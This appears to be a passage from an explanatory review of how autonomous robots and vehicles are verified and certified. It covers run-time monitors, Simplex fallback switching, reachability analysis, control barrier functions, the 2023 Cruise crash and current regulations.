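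Desai and colleagues used more than 1,000 simulated flights to learn how wide the tube should be and how long each leg should take. In a further test, two of 50 flights violated the resulting assumptions. A wider tube would have reduced such violations but also ruled out routes near obstacles. The off-line check was still valuable, since within minutes it found that the software allowed take-off with a low battery. Simulation missed this because every simulated flight began with a full battery.

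### Keeping probabilities up to date

A requirement such as "at least 85% of attempts to take the lift succeed" depends on estimated probabilities, which can change during the day. One response is quantitative verification at run time, in which the robot updates a probabilistic model from its own observations and checks the requirement again. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) divides this work into two stages. Before the mission, a computer does the computationally demanding analysis and produces a formula with the unknown probabilities as symbols. During the mission, the robot only has to substitute the latest estimates into it.

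For the delivery robot waiting at a lift, the formula for the probability of eventually getting in is p/(1 − w), where p is the probability of getting in during any minute and w is the probability of having to keep waiting. With the original figures, p = 0.6 and w = 0.3, the result is 0.857. If visiting hours change p to 0.4 and w to 0.5, it falls to 0.8 and the requirement fails.

The robot also needs to know how far to trust a few new observations. Zhao and colleagues start with a range for each probability and a range for how many observations the earlier estimate is worth. Suppose the hospital's engineers put p between 0.55 and 0.65 and give this estimate the weight of 20 to 80 observations. If the robot then gets into the lift in 30 of 50 minutes, the range narrows to between 0.57 and 0.63. If it gets in during only 20 of the 50, the range moves to between 0.44 and 0.55 and widens slightly,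 a sign that the new data conflict with the earlier estimate.

Catastrophic failures need different treatment, because a robot that has never had one would estimate their rate as zero. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) ask experts only for the chance that the rate lies in each of a few broad bands. In their test, the lowest band had a chance of about 88% and the next about 10%. The method then calculates the highest and lowest estimates of the rate consistent with the experts' answers and the time that has passed without a failure. The highest estimate falls as this time increases, but never below the top of the lowest band, however long the robot runs safely.

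In a simulated test mission, an underwater vehicle inspected six chains that anchor floating wind turbines and cleaned those that needed it. The vehicle had to keep the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5%, stay within its remaining energy and clean as many chains as possible. Before each attempt at cleaning, it checked the possible plans for the remaining chains. There were 64 plans at the first chain and 32 at the second.

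At the third chain, the vehicle compared eight plans that included cleaning it, and all eight met the limits. The first attempt failed, and with updated estimates and less energy, only seven plans met the limits. After the second attempt failed, five did, and the third attempt succeeded. By the time the vehicle was cleaning the last chain, it had cleaned three chains and skipped one, and another had not needed cleaning.

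The simulated mission shows that a vehicle can revise its plans this way, but a single run cannot show how often the method prevents damage. The number of plans also doubles with each additional chain. Zhao and colleagues list the resulting growth in computation among the method's limitations, along with the expertise needed to build the model and the difficulty of obtaining even rough initial beliefs.

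### Where monitors fail

A monitor depends on the robot's sensors. If the laser scanner misses a patient lying on the floor, a monitor that uses the same scanner will also miss the patient. To estimate a person's speed, the software must also recognise the same person in successive readings. In Tempe, Uber's software kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier movements, so a speed monitor that relied on them would repeatedly have had nothing to compare. Engineers can add a check that the camera and scanner agree, but this check fails if both miss the same thing.

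The warning may also come too late. If the robot can see 10 m down a corridor, it detects the running nurse when she is still 9.1 m away and can stop in time. If she comes round a corner 6 m away, she is only 5.1 m away at the next reading. The robot needs 5.625 m to stop before she reaches it, so even if it brakes immediately, it is still moving, though slowly, when they collide. To prevent this, the robot has to slow down as it approaches blind corners, even though no assumption has failed yet.

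Some assumptions are not tested until the robot depends on them. A wet floor that reduces braking to 80% does not affect a robot driving at a steady speed. The monitor can detect the problem only when the robot brakes for someone, and by then the gap may be too small. Engineers could have the robot test its brakes at intervals in an empty corridor, but this would not reveal a puddle further on.

Finally, a monitor checks only what somebody has written down. ModelPlex detects unexpected changes in the quantities that the model contains. In the infusion-tube example, the model leaves out the tube, and the distances and speeds may match the model at every step, so ModelPlex may not detect that anything is wrong.

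In *Verifying autonomous systems*, slides for a 2021 workshop, the computer scientist Michael Fisher objected more broadly that it is "far too popular" to build an autonomous system, let it act freely, and use run-time verification to flag bad behaviour. He would rather prove in advance how the decision-making component chooses its actions, simulate or monitor the lower-level controllers, and test the whole robot in practice.

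Fisher is right about a monitor with no proof behind it. It can report that a robot has made a dangerous decision, but if it reports nothing, there is still little reason to expect that the next decision will be safe. A monitor that checks a proof's assumptions is more useful, because the proof covers the robot's behaviour while those assumptions hold. Fisher himself was one of the researchers on the cruise-control study.

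He also warns that all probabilistic models of real surroundings are wrong, often very wrong, and that nobody knows by how much. The ranges used for the underwater vehicle partly address this, since they account for uncertainty in each rate, but not in the structure of the model. If the model has no state for a vehicle tangled in a fishing net, the calculated probability of failure leaves out that danger, however carefully the vehicle updates its rates.

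Even if an alarm correctly signals in time that the proof no longer applies, the robot still needs an action whose safety does not depend on the failed assumption. Stopping, for example, is safe in an empty corridor but may not be in front of an emergency trolley.

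## How can safety be enforced in a situation nobody analysed?

Before deployment, engineers can prepare a simple action, such as braking to a stop, and prove which states it is safe from. As long as the robot stays in those states, its main software can do anything, because the simple action is always available. Nobody needs to have analysed the robot's current situation, such as a corridor full of beds on the day a ward moves. But the engineers must ensure that the robot switches to the simple action in time and that the action really is safe.

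### A main controller and a fallback

The Simplex architecture, which engineers have used in aircraft and robots, has three parts:

- **Main controller:** performs well, but nobody has verified it. It might be a neural network.
- **Fallback controller:** is simple and separately verified, and takes over when the main controller would break a safety limit.
- **Switching rule:** checks the robot's state at regular intervals and decides which controller is in charge.

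The delivery robot's fallback controller could brake at 1 m/s² until the robot stops. By the invariant proved earlier, braking from full speed prevents contact while the robot is moving if the nearest person is more than 3.375 m away. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the robot safe from there. The switching rule has to act while the state is still recoverable, which may be well before the main controller does anything visibly wrong.

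*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for how early the switch to the fallback controller must happen. The rule runs every Δ seconds and switches if any possible commands could make the state unrecoverable within 2Δ. The window is 2Δ because one Δ may pass before the next check and another before the fallback controller sends its first command. If Δ is 0.2 s, the delivery robot and an approaching person can close 1.2 m in 2Δ, so at full speed the rule switches when the gap is 4.575 m or less.

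The proof that this works rests on an invariant. At every moment, one of these statements is true:

- The fallback controller is in charge and the state is recoverable.
- The main controller is in charge and no command could make the state unrecoverable within Δ.

The rule leaves the main controller in charge only if no command can make the state unrecoverable within 2Δ, so at least Δ of that margin remains at the next check. If the rule switches to the fallback controller, the state stays recoverable for the Δ that the fallback controller may need to act, after which its own proof applies. The rule returns control to the main controller only when the margin is again 2Δ. The robot therefore never leaves the recoverable states.

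For this argument, engineers only need to know which commands the main controller can send, and they assume it sends the worst ones. They must still prove off-line that the fallback controller keeps every recoverable state recoverable and that both controllers run at least once every Δ.

Desai and colleagues add a condition that makes the robot useful as well as safe. From every recoverable state, the fallback controller must eventually bring the robot to a state where the main controller can resume. Braking does not meet this condition in a hospital, because a nurse standing just in front of the stopped robot can keep it there indefinitely.

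### SOTER's drones

SOTER is a programming framework that generates the switching software. Desai and colleagues used it for a surveillance drone, with one pair of controllers for planning a route, one for following it, and one for managing the battery. The battery rule lands the drone if the worst possible power use over the next 2Δ would leave too little charge to land from its maximum height.

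In one simulated test, the drone flew between four points. It took 10 s on average with only the main controller, but sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 s with only the fallback controller and 14 s with both.

In a longer test, the drone flew about 1,505 km in 104 simulated hours. Fallback controllers took control 109 times to avoid a potential failure, and the main controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In all these crashes, the switching rule had correctly selected the fallback controller, but the computer did not run it in time.

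The proof had assumed that it would. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes. That is plausible, but they left it for future work.

The experiments also relied on the assumptions that every obstacle was stationary and known in advance and that there was no wind. They therefore show how to protect a robot from its own faulty software, including a route planner with deliberately inserted bugs, but provide much less evidence about how to protect it from unfamiliar surroundings.

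### Checking each plan against everything others could do

Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that road traffic has at least 10⁸² distinct situations. They reach this figure by allowing 20 values for each of 63 quantities that describe a car, ten other road users and five lanes. No computer could check all these situations before deployment, but a car on the road only has to check its current one.

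On-line reachability analysis does this while the car drives. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tested it on a real car. For every new plan, the software takes these steps:

1. It adds a final manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop in a safe place.
2. It divides the plan into short intervals and calculates every position that each other road user could occupy in each interval.
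3. It does the same for the car itself, allowing for sensor errors, bumps and imprecise steering.
4. It accepts the plan only if the car's region never overlaps anyone else's and never leaves the road.

The basic calculation for other vehicles is short. If a vehicle starts at position s with velocity v, and its acceleration never exceeds a in any direction, then after t seconds it must be inside a circle with

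centre s + vt and radius ½at²

Pek and colleagues set the maximum acceleration for cars at 8 m/s², which gives the region a car could reach a radius of 4 m after one second and 64 m after four. The software then removes positions that a vehicle could reach only by breaking a rule, such as driving backwards in its lane. The regions are deliberately too large, so the software may reject a safe plan, but it never accepts one that could cause a collision within the model.

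Althoff and Dolan's car performed 27 double lane changes at 7.5 m/s on a former steel production site in Pittsburgh. The obstacle and the other cars were simulated to avoid a real crash if something failed. In one scenario, the manoeuvre failed the safety check because an oncoming car was too close.

Pek and colleagues turned the method into a safety layer that works beneath any route planner. In one of their simulations, a pedestrian suddenly crosses on a red light in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car avoids a collision by following a fail-safe plan that the software had already checked. Similarly, *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachability analysis to check driving decisions made by a large language model.

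### How each accepted plan preserves safety

A plan that is safe for a few seconds can lead to safety for a whole journey, by induction:

- **Start:** the car is parked in a safe place, so it already has a safe plan, which is to stay there.
- **Each cycle:** suppose the car is following an accepted plan. The planner proposes a new one that branches off at the point the car will reach when the check is finished. If the new plan passes, the car follows it. If it fails, the car keeps to the old plan.

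The old plan is still safe in the second case because its check covered every position that the others could have reached by now. In both cases, the car ends the cycle with an accepted plan that finishes in a safe stop. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

The car brakes to a stop only if it repeatedly fails to find a new plan. The reason for the failure matters little, because Pek and colleagues keep the current fail-safe plan in a separate memory, so the car can follow it even if the main computer breaks down.

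The induction assumes that other road users stay within their predicted regions and that the place where the car stops remains safe afterwards.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another. A control barrier function corrects the main controller's commands gradually instead. It is a function h that gives every state x a number, which is zero or more if the state is safe. The robot may use a command u only if

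ḣ(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is a function that is zero at zero and increases with h. The robot may use up its safety margin quickly while the margin is large, but only more slowly as it shrinks. When the margin is zero, the condition allows no further decrease, so h never becomes negative.

For the delivery robot, h can be the actual gap minus the gap that braking requires:

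h = g − v²/2b − Vv/b

Let the command u be the robot's acceleration. If a person approaches at the assumed top speed V, then

ḣ = −(v + V)(1 + u/b)

Full braking means u = −b, which makes ḣ zero. The robot therefore always has at least one permitted command while it is moving, and engineers can prove this before deployment. The table shows what the condition requires at 1.5 m/s if α(h) = h, in metres and seconds.

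| Gap to the person | Margin h | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| 6.375 m | 3 m | It may keep its speed but not accelerate |
| 4.875 m | 1.5 m | Brake at 0.5 m/s² or more |
| 3.375 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 1 m/s² |

If α(h) is 5h, the robot can keep its speed until the gap is 3.975 m, but then has to brake more suddenly. In each cycle, the software usually picks the permitted command closest to the main controller's command, which it leaves unchanged when nobody is near.

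The condition has to hold at every instant, so a computer that sends commands only every 0.2 s needs some extra margin. The condition also relies on the brakes performing as modelled. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, note that the method tends to fail when disturbances that the designers left out of the function make a robot's movements unreliable. If a wet floor reduces the delivery robot's braking to 80% of the modelled value, h falls at 0.6 m/s at zero margin and full speed, even under full braking.

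### What engineers must know in advance

| Method | What engineers supply and prove before deployment | What the robot calculates while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A fallback controller, the states it can recover from, and the range of possible commands | Whether the state could become unrecoverable before the fallback controller acts |
| On-line reachability | Limits on how the robot and others can move, and a definition of a safe stopping place | Where everyone could be during the plan, and whether the plan avoids them |
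| Control barrier function | The function h, and a proof that some available command always meets the condition | The permitted command closest to the one the main controller wants |

On-line reachability suits unfamiliar surroundings best because nobody has to know the arrangement of people and obstacles beforehand, but it needs the most computation. SOTER's recoverable states came from a map, so engineers would have to recalculate them for a new building.

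The hard part of using a control barrier function is finding h, which is much like finding an invariant. Crowds can make this harder because, if each nearby person adds a condition, the robot needs a single command that satisfies every condition. Full braking meets them all for the delivery robot, but an aircraft that cannot stop in the air might have no such command when two other aircraft approach it.

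The methods also overlap, since the final stop in an accepted plan acts like a Simplex fallback that the software computes for the current situation.

### Model checking on board

A robot can also run a model checker as it drives. *Fractionated Software for Networked Cyber-Physical Systems* (Stehr, Talcott and colleagues) proposed this "just-in-time" verification, which examines only the states a system can reach from its present one and so largely avoids state-space explosion. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (Yang and Holvoet, 2022) outlined a version for robot decisions that generates and checks one state at a time.

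Chandler and colleagues built a small model checker into the code of a real robot with a low-powered computer. When something blocks its way, the robot makes a simple model of the obstacles it can see and the actions it could take. The model checker then checks whether every sequence of actions in the model fails to avoid the obstacles. If not, it returns a counterexample, which is a sequence that does avoid them, and the robot uses it as a plan.

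The researchers tested the robot in a cul-de-sac and with a free-standing obstacle. It performed significantly better than a robot that could plan only one step ahead. Earlier work with a simulated car and a standard model checker had a delay of about three seconds per plan, in which time the delivery robot would travel 4.5 m. Verification took only around 20 milliseconds, and most of the delay came from compiling the model and passing messages between programs.

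The method assumes that the surroundings stay still while the robot carries out its plan. It could therefore get the delivery robot out of a dead end between parked beds, but the robot would need a separate safeguard for people.

### Certified stopping for robots that are not round

A rectangular robot, unlike a round one, sweeps out extra space when it turns. A robot 0.90 m long and 0.62 m wide can drive straight through a 0.9 m doorway with 14 cm to spare on each side, but it cannot turn round there because its diagonal is 1.09 m.

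Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, describe a planner for such robots. Each task in their main test required a robot of this size to pass through a door, turn, and stop within 5 cm of a target. The planner accepts a sequence of movements only if it can certify three things for every permitted error in sensing, steering and braking:

- The whole body stays clear of obstacles.
- The robot can brake safely at any point where it might have to.
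- Every position in which it could come to rest is within the target area.

When a plan fails only because of the final position, the planner uses the details of the failure to adjust the last movement and then rechecks the whole plan.

The planner certified 61 of 139 tasks within 15 s but only 20 within 5 s. An ordinary route planner found routes for 119 of the same tasks, but only 13 of these routes led to a certified plan after conversion to the required format. Finding a route through a door is evidently much easier than proving that the robot can stop where it should. Some of the uncertified tasks may have had safe plans that the software did not find in time. With a tolerance of 15 cm, it certified 102 tasks.

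Zheng and colleagues use induction to extend the guarantee to a sequence of plans, provided that every position where one plan may end is a permitted starting position for the next. They do not guarantee that a robot stays safe after it stops, because its surroundings may change. The proof of their verification software has not been checked by computer.

### Where enforcement fails

All these methods keep the robot out of inevitable collision states, from which no command can prevent a collision. A robot can still enter such a state, even if its controller works correctly, when someone appears from a hidden place. To prevent this, its software has to allow for the possibility that a person may be behind every closed door. The safe-gap formula would then require the delivery robot to slow to 0.37 m/s to pass a door at a distance of 1 m.

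Computing time is another constraint. Althoff and Dolan's laptop needed 4.2 s to check a 7.5 s manoeuvre, so each new plan had to branch off several seconds ahead. The safety layer of Pek and colleagues needed 14 to 16 ms in its two test scenarios. Heß, Althoff and Sattel say that verification during operation often takes too much computation to be feasible, so they calculate the reachable sets for a collection of standard movements before deployment, and the robot can then combine those movements.

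The predicted regions depend on assumptions about other road users. Althoff and Dolan assume that the sensors detect every relevant road user, that their models cover all relevant behaviour, and that others obey traffic rules until the software detects a violation. The resulting guarantee is called legal safety, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines to mean that the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules.

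Dropping a rule after someone breaks it is sensible, but the first violation may leave too little time to react. The numerical limits can also be wrong. In the red-light simulation, Pek and colleagues assume that pedestrians never accelerate by more than 0.6 m/s². Someone who goes from a walk at 1.4 m/s to a run at 3 m/s within a second accelerates by at least 1.6 m/s², almost three times that limit.

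Sensor errors raise a similar problem. Althoff and Dolan set some of their limits at three standard deviations, which would cover 99.7% of readings. At ten readings a second, a sensor would exceed such a limit once or twice a minute. The proof does not cover those readings, though a single one may do no harm.

Wider limits make the guarantee more reliable but the robot less useful. The delivery robot needs 1.7 s to react and stop from full speed, and in that time a person can reach any point within 2.55 m. In a corridor 2.4 m wide, a person could therefore step across the full width before the robot stopped, so the robot can never pass anyone at full speed.

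Looking further ahead makes this worse. Pek and colleagues warn that the predicted regions may eventually block the entire road, so they verify only the first part of a long plan together with a short fail-safe manoeuvre. Gentle braking is more comfortable but takes longer. From 50 km/h, a car stops in about 1.7 s at 8 m/s² and in 3.5 s at 4 m/s². The circle that another car could reach in that time grows from a radius of 12 m to 48 m. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and caution.

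The same paper points out that stopping is not always safe. A car that stops while crossing another lane blocks the traffic there, much as the delivery robot could block an emergency trolley. Many designs therefore include a further manoeuvre to move the vehicle out of the way.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, performed such a manoeuvre with a pedestrian trapped under it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

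A human-driven car hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the path of the Cruise vehicle. The vehicle could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 s before the impact, but it hit her at 18.6 mph. It stopped within two seconds, with the pedestrian underneath. The software had not detected that anyone was there, and about a twentieth of a second later the vehicle began to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but the software detected a slipping wheel and stopped the car.

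Cruise had designed the car to stay where it was after some collisions and to pull out of traffic after others. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software misclassified this crash as a side collision and therefore directed the car to pull over. This happened partly because the car's own body blocked its laser scanners' view of the pedestrian. A camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them.

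Koopman reports that the investigators found no hardware or software fault. The fallback manoeuvre worked as designed, but it was safe only if nobody was under the car. An on-line check could also have wrongly passed the manoeuvre as safe if it had used the same record of nearby objects, because the software had already lost track of the pedestrian.

The industry calls the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that any stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash meets this definition, even if the remaining risk is not minimal. He argues that the car should have needed at least a remote worker's approval before moving again. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then.

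Waiting is a better default after a collision, since staying in a city lane for a few seconds usually matters less than the chance that someone is trapped. But no single default is right everywhere. A car stopped on a railway crossing, for example, may need to move at once.

Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in this crash. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing would probably miss such a rare failure. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

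### What still has to be proved off-line

With these methods, nobody has to predict where people, beds and trolleys will be, or what the main controller will do about them. The robot measures its surroundings and checks each command or plan at the time it is needed. If the hospital rearranges a ward overnight, on-line reachability can use the same proof the next morning.

Engineers still have to prove before deployment that the checking procedure preserves safety from one cycle to the next, and verify the fallback controller, the checking code and its running time. Pek and colleagues argue that this is much less work than certifying a whole car. Developers can change the route planner at any time without certifying it. The prototype modules of the safety layer have only a few thousand lines of code, which a model checker might be able to verify.

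The robot also depends on limits on physical behaviour that it cannot always measure itself. If the hospital fits tyres with less grip, engineers must recalculate the braking distance. The robot can measure how fast a child's scooter is moving now, but not the top speed of someone who has not yet come round the corner.

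## How do certifiers combine evidence from before and after deployment?

A certifier assessing the delivery robot has a proof that depends on assumptions, monitors that check some of those assumptions, and a verified way for the robot to stop. The certifier must still decide whether the hospital may use the robot and how long that decision should stand. The newest rules for automated vehicles, and several proposals for robots, make approval depend partly on checks that continue while the machine is in use.

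### What a traditional certificate assumes

Under type approval, which EU countries use for cars, an authority tests and approves a vehicle before anyone may sell it. US manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In both systems, the evidence traditionally describes a fixed design, so it covers every copy, but a software update can change the design of a robot already in use.

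Certifiers also assume that they know the setting in which a system will operate. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues list three common assumptions: the system will meet a finite set of hazards, engineers can identify these hazards beforehand, and the set will not change during the system's life.

These assumptions let engineers calculate risks too small to measure. In aviation, catastrophic failures typically have to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. If two independent parts each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 10 billion. This method works well for parts that wear out, but it leaves out accidents in which every part works perfectly, such as a robot driving through a patient's infusion tube.

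### Safety cases and their assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to a safety claim. For the delivery robot, the main claim might be "This robot is acceptably safe for carrying medicines between adult wards." Several smaller claims would support it:

- **The robot never touches anyone while moving, if its assumptions hold.** The evidence is the proof.
- **People on these wards rarely move faster than 1.5 m/s.** The evidence is a set of measurements from the corridors.
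- **The scanner detects people in time.** The evidence comes from tests, including tests with people lying on the floor.
- **If someone does move faster, the robot is unlikely to injure them seriously.** The evidence comes from crash tests and from trials of the monitor and the brakes.

The claim about walking speed could become false if the hospital moved its children's clinic next door, and nobody may notice if the safety case exists only on paper. Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that engineers turn the assumptions and limits in the safety case into a "safety model" that the robot's software can check. A separate "self model" describes how each component should behave. In their example, a sensor that should send 20 updates a second sends only 10, so the software classifies the sensor as faulty. The robot might then ignore that sensor, change its mission or alert an operator.

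They call this self-certification, but the robot only checks whether it is still within the limits of its certificate. They do not expect it to issue itself a new one.

A certifier could also approve a formula instead of a single limit. If a slow scanner doubled the delivery robot's reaction time to 0.4 s, the safe-gap formula would require 4.575 m instead of 3.975 m. The robot could keep working with the longer gap without a new assessment.

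Leahy and colleagues discuss a more ambitious idea, in which a robot updates its own verification by running new tests or simulations. They point out that someone would then have to verify the software that does this.

### Approving one use in one place at a time

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing a single yes-or-no decision with a list of permitted combinations of use and context. For example, a certifier might permit deliveries at 1.5 m/s in the staff corridor but not beside the children's ward, and revise the list as evidence arrives. The paper compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for limited uses, then widens the approval as further studies show it is safe.

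Developers begin by describing the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, what counts as success in each context, and the variations it should withstand. The system then goes through three stages of testing:

1. **Early-phase testing** takes place in a laboratory or a similar setting. Developers check that the modules work together as intended, and build formal models of the system.
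2. **Transitional testing** takes place in realistic surroundings under close control. Testers deliberately put the system into difficult situations to find out where it fails.
3. **Confirmatory testing** takes place in normal use, within the permitted pairs. Close monitoring continues at first and decreases as evidence builds up.

A surprise at any stage can send the system back to an earlier one.

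Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a drone and a ground robot that deliver packages in the same area. If the drone loses its radio connection, it has to land where it is, possibly on top of the robot. Their model represents street intersections as squares on a grid. The drone loses its connection with probability p₁, and once grounded it reconnects with probability p₂. The requirement is

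¬Crash U Goal

which means that the drone reaches its goal and does not crash before then. Nobody knows p₁ and p₂ at first, so the model keeps them as symbols. For a range of values, a model checker then calculates the drone's best strategy and its probability of success.

The designers first assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal, which gives the drone a success rate of at least about 93%. If later tests show that the two probabilities differ, the designers return to the first stage and repeat the calculation with separate values. The result might lead a certifier to approve the drone only where p₁ is at most 0.15. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, so a city centre could exceed this limit even if a suburb meets it.

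To qualify the drone for the city, the designers could fit a better radio or ask for more signal towers. They could also have the drone fly from roof to roof and land only on roofs. In the model, this strategy succeeds for any values of p₁ and p₂, although the drone may wait on a roof for a very long time. A certifier should prefer this strategy where roofs are available, because nobody then has to keep measuring the signal.

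Measuring p₁ takes a fair amount of data. If the drone loses its connection in 10 of 100 trials, the best estimate of p₁ is 0.10, but at 95% confidence the true value could be as high as 0.16. With 20 losses in 200 trials, the upper limit falls to about 0.14, which is low enough. Both limits assume that the trials are independent, but a real drone might lose its signal every time it passes one particular building.

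The 93% figure is only an illustration. A certifier would need a breakdown of the other 7%, which could include both crashes and packages that never arrive, because these call for very different limits.

Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that state-space explosion is not a serious obstacle to their method, because the model need only supply part of the evidence and tests supply the rest. This is reasonable. However, the method also depends on recognising the current context, and a map cannot show that a child on a scooter has entered the staff corridor.

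### Different evidence for different decisions

The framework of Fisher and colleagues divides up the robot's decisions instead of its surroundings. It has three layers, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

- **Reactions** are fast, low-level responses such as steering and braking. Engineers can analyse the control system mathematically and test it.
- **Rules** are explicit requirements, such as keeping the drawer locked until a nurse presents a badge. A model checker can compare the software with them.
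- **Principles** guide the robot when rules conflict or do not cover the situation. For example, a robot carrying urgent blood may have to decide whether to hold up an emergency trolley.

Fisher and colleagues stress that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted as it did. A car may break the speed limit because it has stored the wrong limit, or because it has concluded that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. Better data would fix the first problem, but whether speeding is acceptable in the second case is a legal question. When they wrote, German law did not allow drivers to exceed the limit even in life-threatening situations. Regulators have to state such priorities before engineers can verify that a robot follows them.

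A certifier could combine this framework with dynamic certification to work out which evidence a change affects. If the robot moves to another building, the certifier needs new evidence about its reactions, because the floors and the people are different. The proof that its software obeys the drawer rule still applies if the software and the badge system are the same. If the maker rewrites the drawer software, that proof has to be redone, but the braking measurements still apply.

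### What current rules require

The table shows the rules as of December 2026. None requires a formal proof, though a developer could usually offer one as evidence.

| Rule | Status | Before approval or use | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on automated driving | Adopted by UN committees in June 2026; No. 185 is not yet in force, and No. 26 takes effect through national rules | Safety case, audits and testing | Monitoring, data recording and reporting |
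| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Replaces the older directive on 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment and technical documentation | Data recording, correction of faults and reporting of risks |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, but detailed regulations are still to come | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Monitoring, reporting and investigation |
| ISO 21448, on road vehicles | Voluntary standard from 2022 | Hazard analysis and testing | Monitoring for new hazards |
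| UL 4600, on autonomous products | Voluntary standard; third edition from 2023 | Safety case and independent assessment | Monitoring of safety indicators |
| ASTM F3269, on aircraft | Voluntary standard; revision from 2021 | Evidence that the monitor and fallback work | Monitoring on board, with automatic switching to the fallback |

The UN rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN committees adopted both on 24 June 2026 (UN News, 2026). Regulation No. 185, for countries that use type approval, entered a six-month objection period on 30 July, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The other version is a technical regulation. Each country under its treaty decides whether to include it in national law and may decline in writing, according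 to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy it into law.

Both versions require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must run a safety management system throughout the vehicle's life, with regular audits, and support its safety case with simulation, track tests and road tests. A Japanese delegate told the UN forum that the rules rely more on these processes and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

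Sidley's analysis found no numerical performance limits in the draft. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS means automated driving system. This resembles passive safety, but an engineer cannot prove that a system meets the requirement until someone defines "cause" in terms of distances, speeds and actions.

The European Union's type-approval rule for fully automated vehicles combines performance tests with documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also send the approval authorities data from vehicles in use.

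The hospital robot does not drive on roads, so in the EU it will come under the Machinery Regulation. Its maker must assess the hazards of any planned change in the robot's behaviour, but only those that are foreseeable when it goes on sale. An outside body must assess safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. Robots with self-evolving behaviour must stay within a defined task and space, and keep records of their safety-related software decisions for a year. Anyone who later makes an unplanned change that creates a new hazard and requires new protective measures takes on the maker's legal duties.

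The UK Act gives a company legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government must monitor how well authorised vehicles perform, and it can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. But Gardner noted in July 2026 that the government still had to write the secondary legislation for approval, licensing and monitoring (*UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*).

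The voluntary standards specify parts of the method. ISO 21448 covers harm that a vehicle causes when nothing has broken, for example because its camera cannot recognise an unusual object. Under this standard, developers reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case should cover, without prescribing particular tests. ASTM F3269 describes an arrangement for aircraft that is similar to the Simplex architecture.

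### An unfinished test or an outdated certificate?

Leahy and colleagues insist that engineers must verify autonomous systems before deploying them in people's daily lives. If a certifier approves a hospital robot and relies on later monitoring to show whether it is safe, patients and visitors become part of the test. The comparison with drug approval is weak here because patients who meet the robot in a corridor haven't agreed to take part, as volunteers in a drug trial have.

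Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" by manufacturers. Even type approval may leave gaps. In a September 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lacked specific assessment provisions.

Supporters of continuing approval reply that a fixed certificate can give false assurance. Fisher, Collins and colleagues expect the system and its surroundings will certainly both change after certification. Consumer Reports agrees that a safety case needs updating as software and operating areas change, so it wants reporting after deployment as well as independent review beforehand.

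Frequent updates make it harder to combine evidence from before and after deployment. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that UN rules regulate AI through developers' management processes, partly to avoid requiring a new approval for every updated model. This would let developers release safety fixes quickly, but it would rely on them to notice when an update makes something else worse. In the same month, Japan raised concerns about systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task. It is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, or to find the cause of an accident. It may be equally hard to show which old test results still apply after an update.

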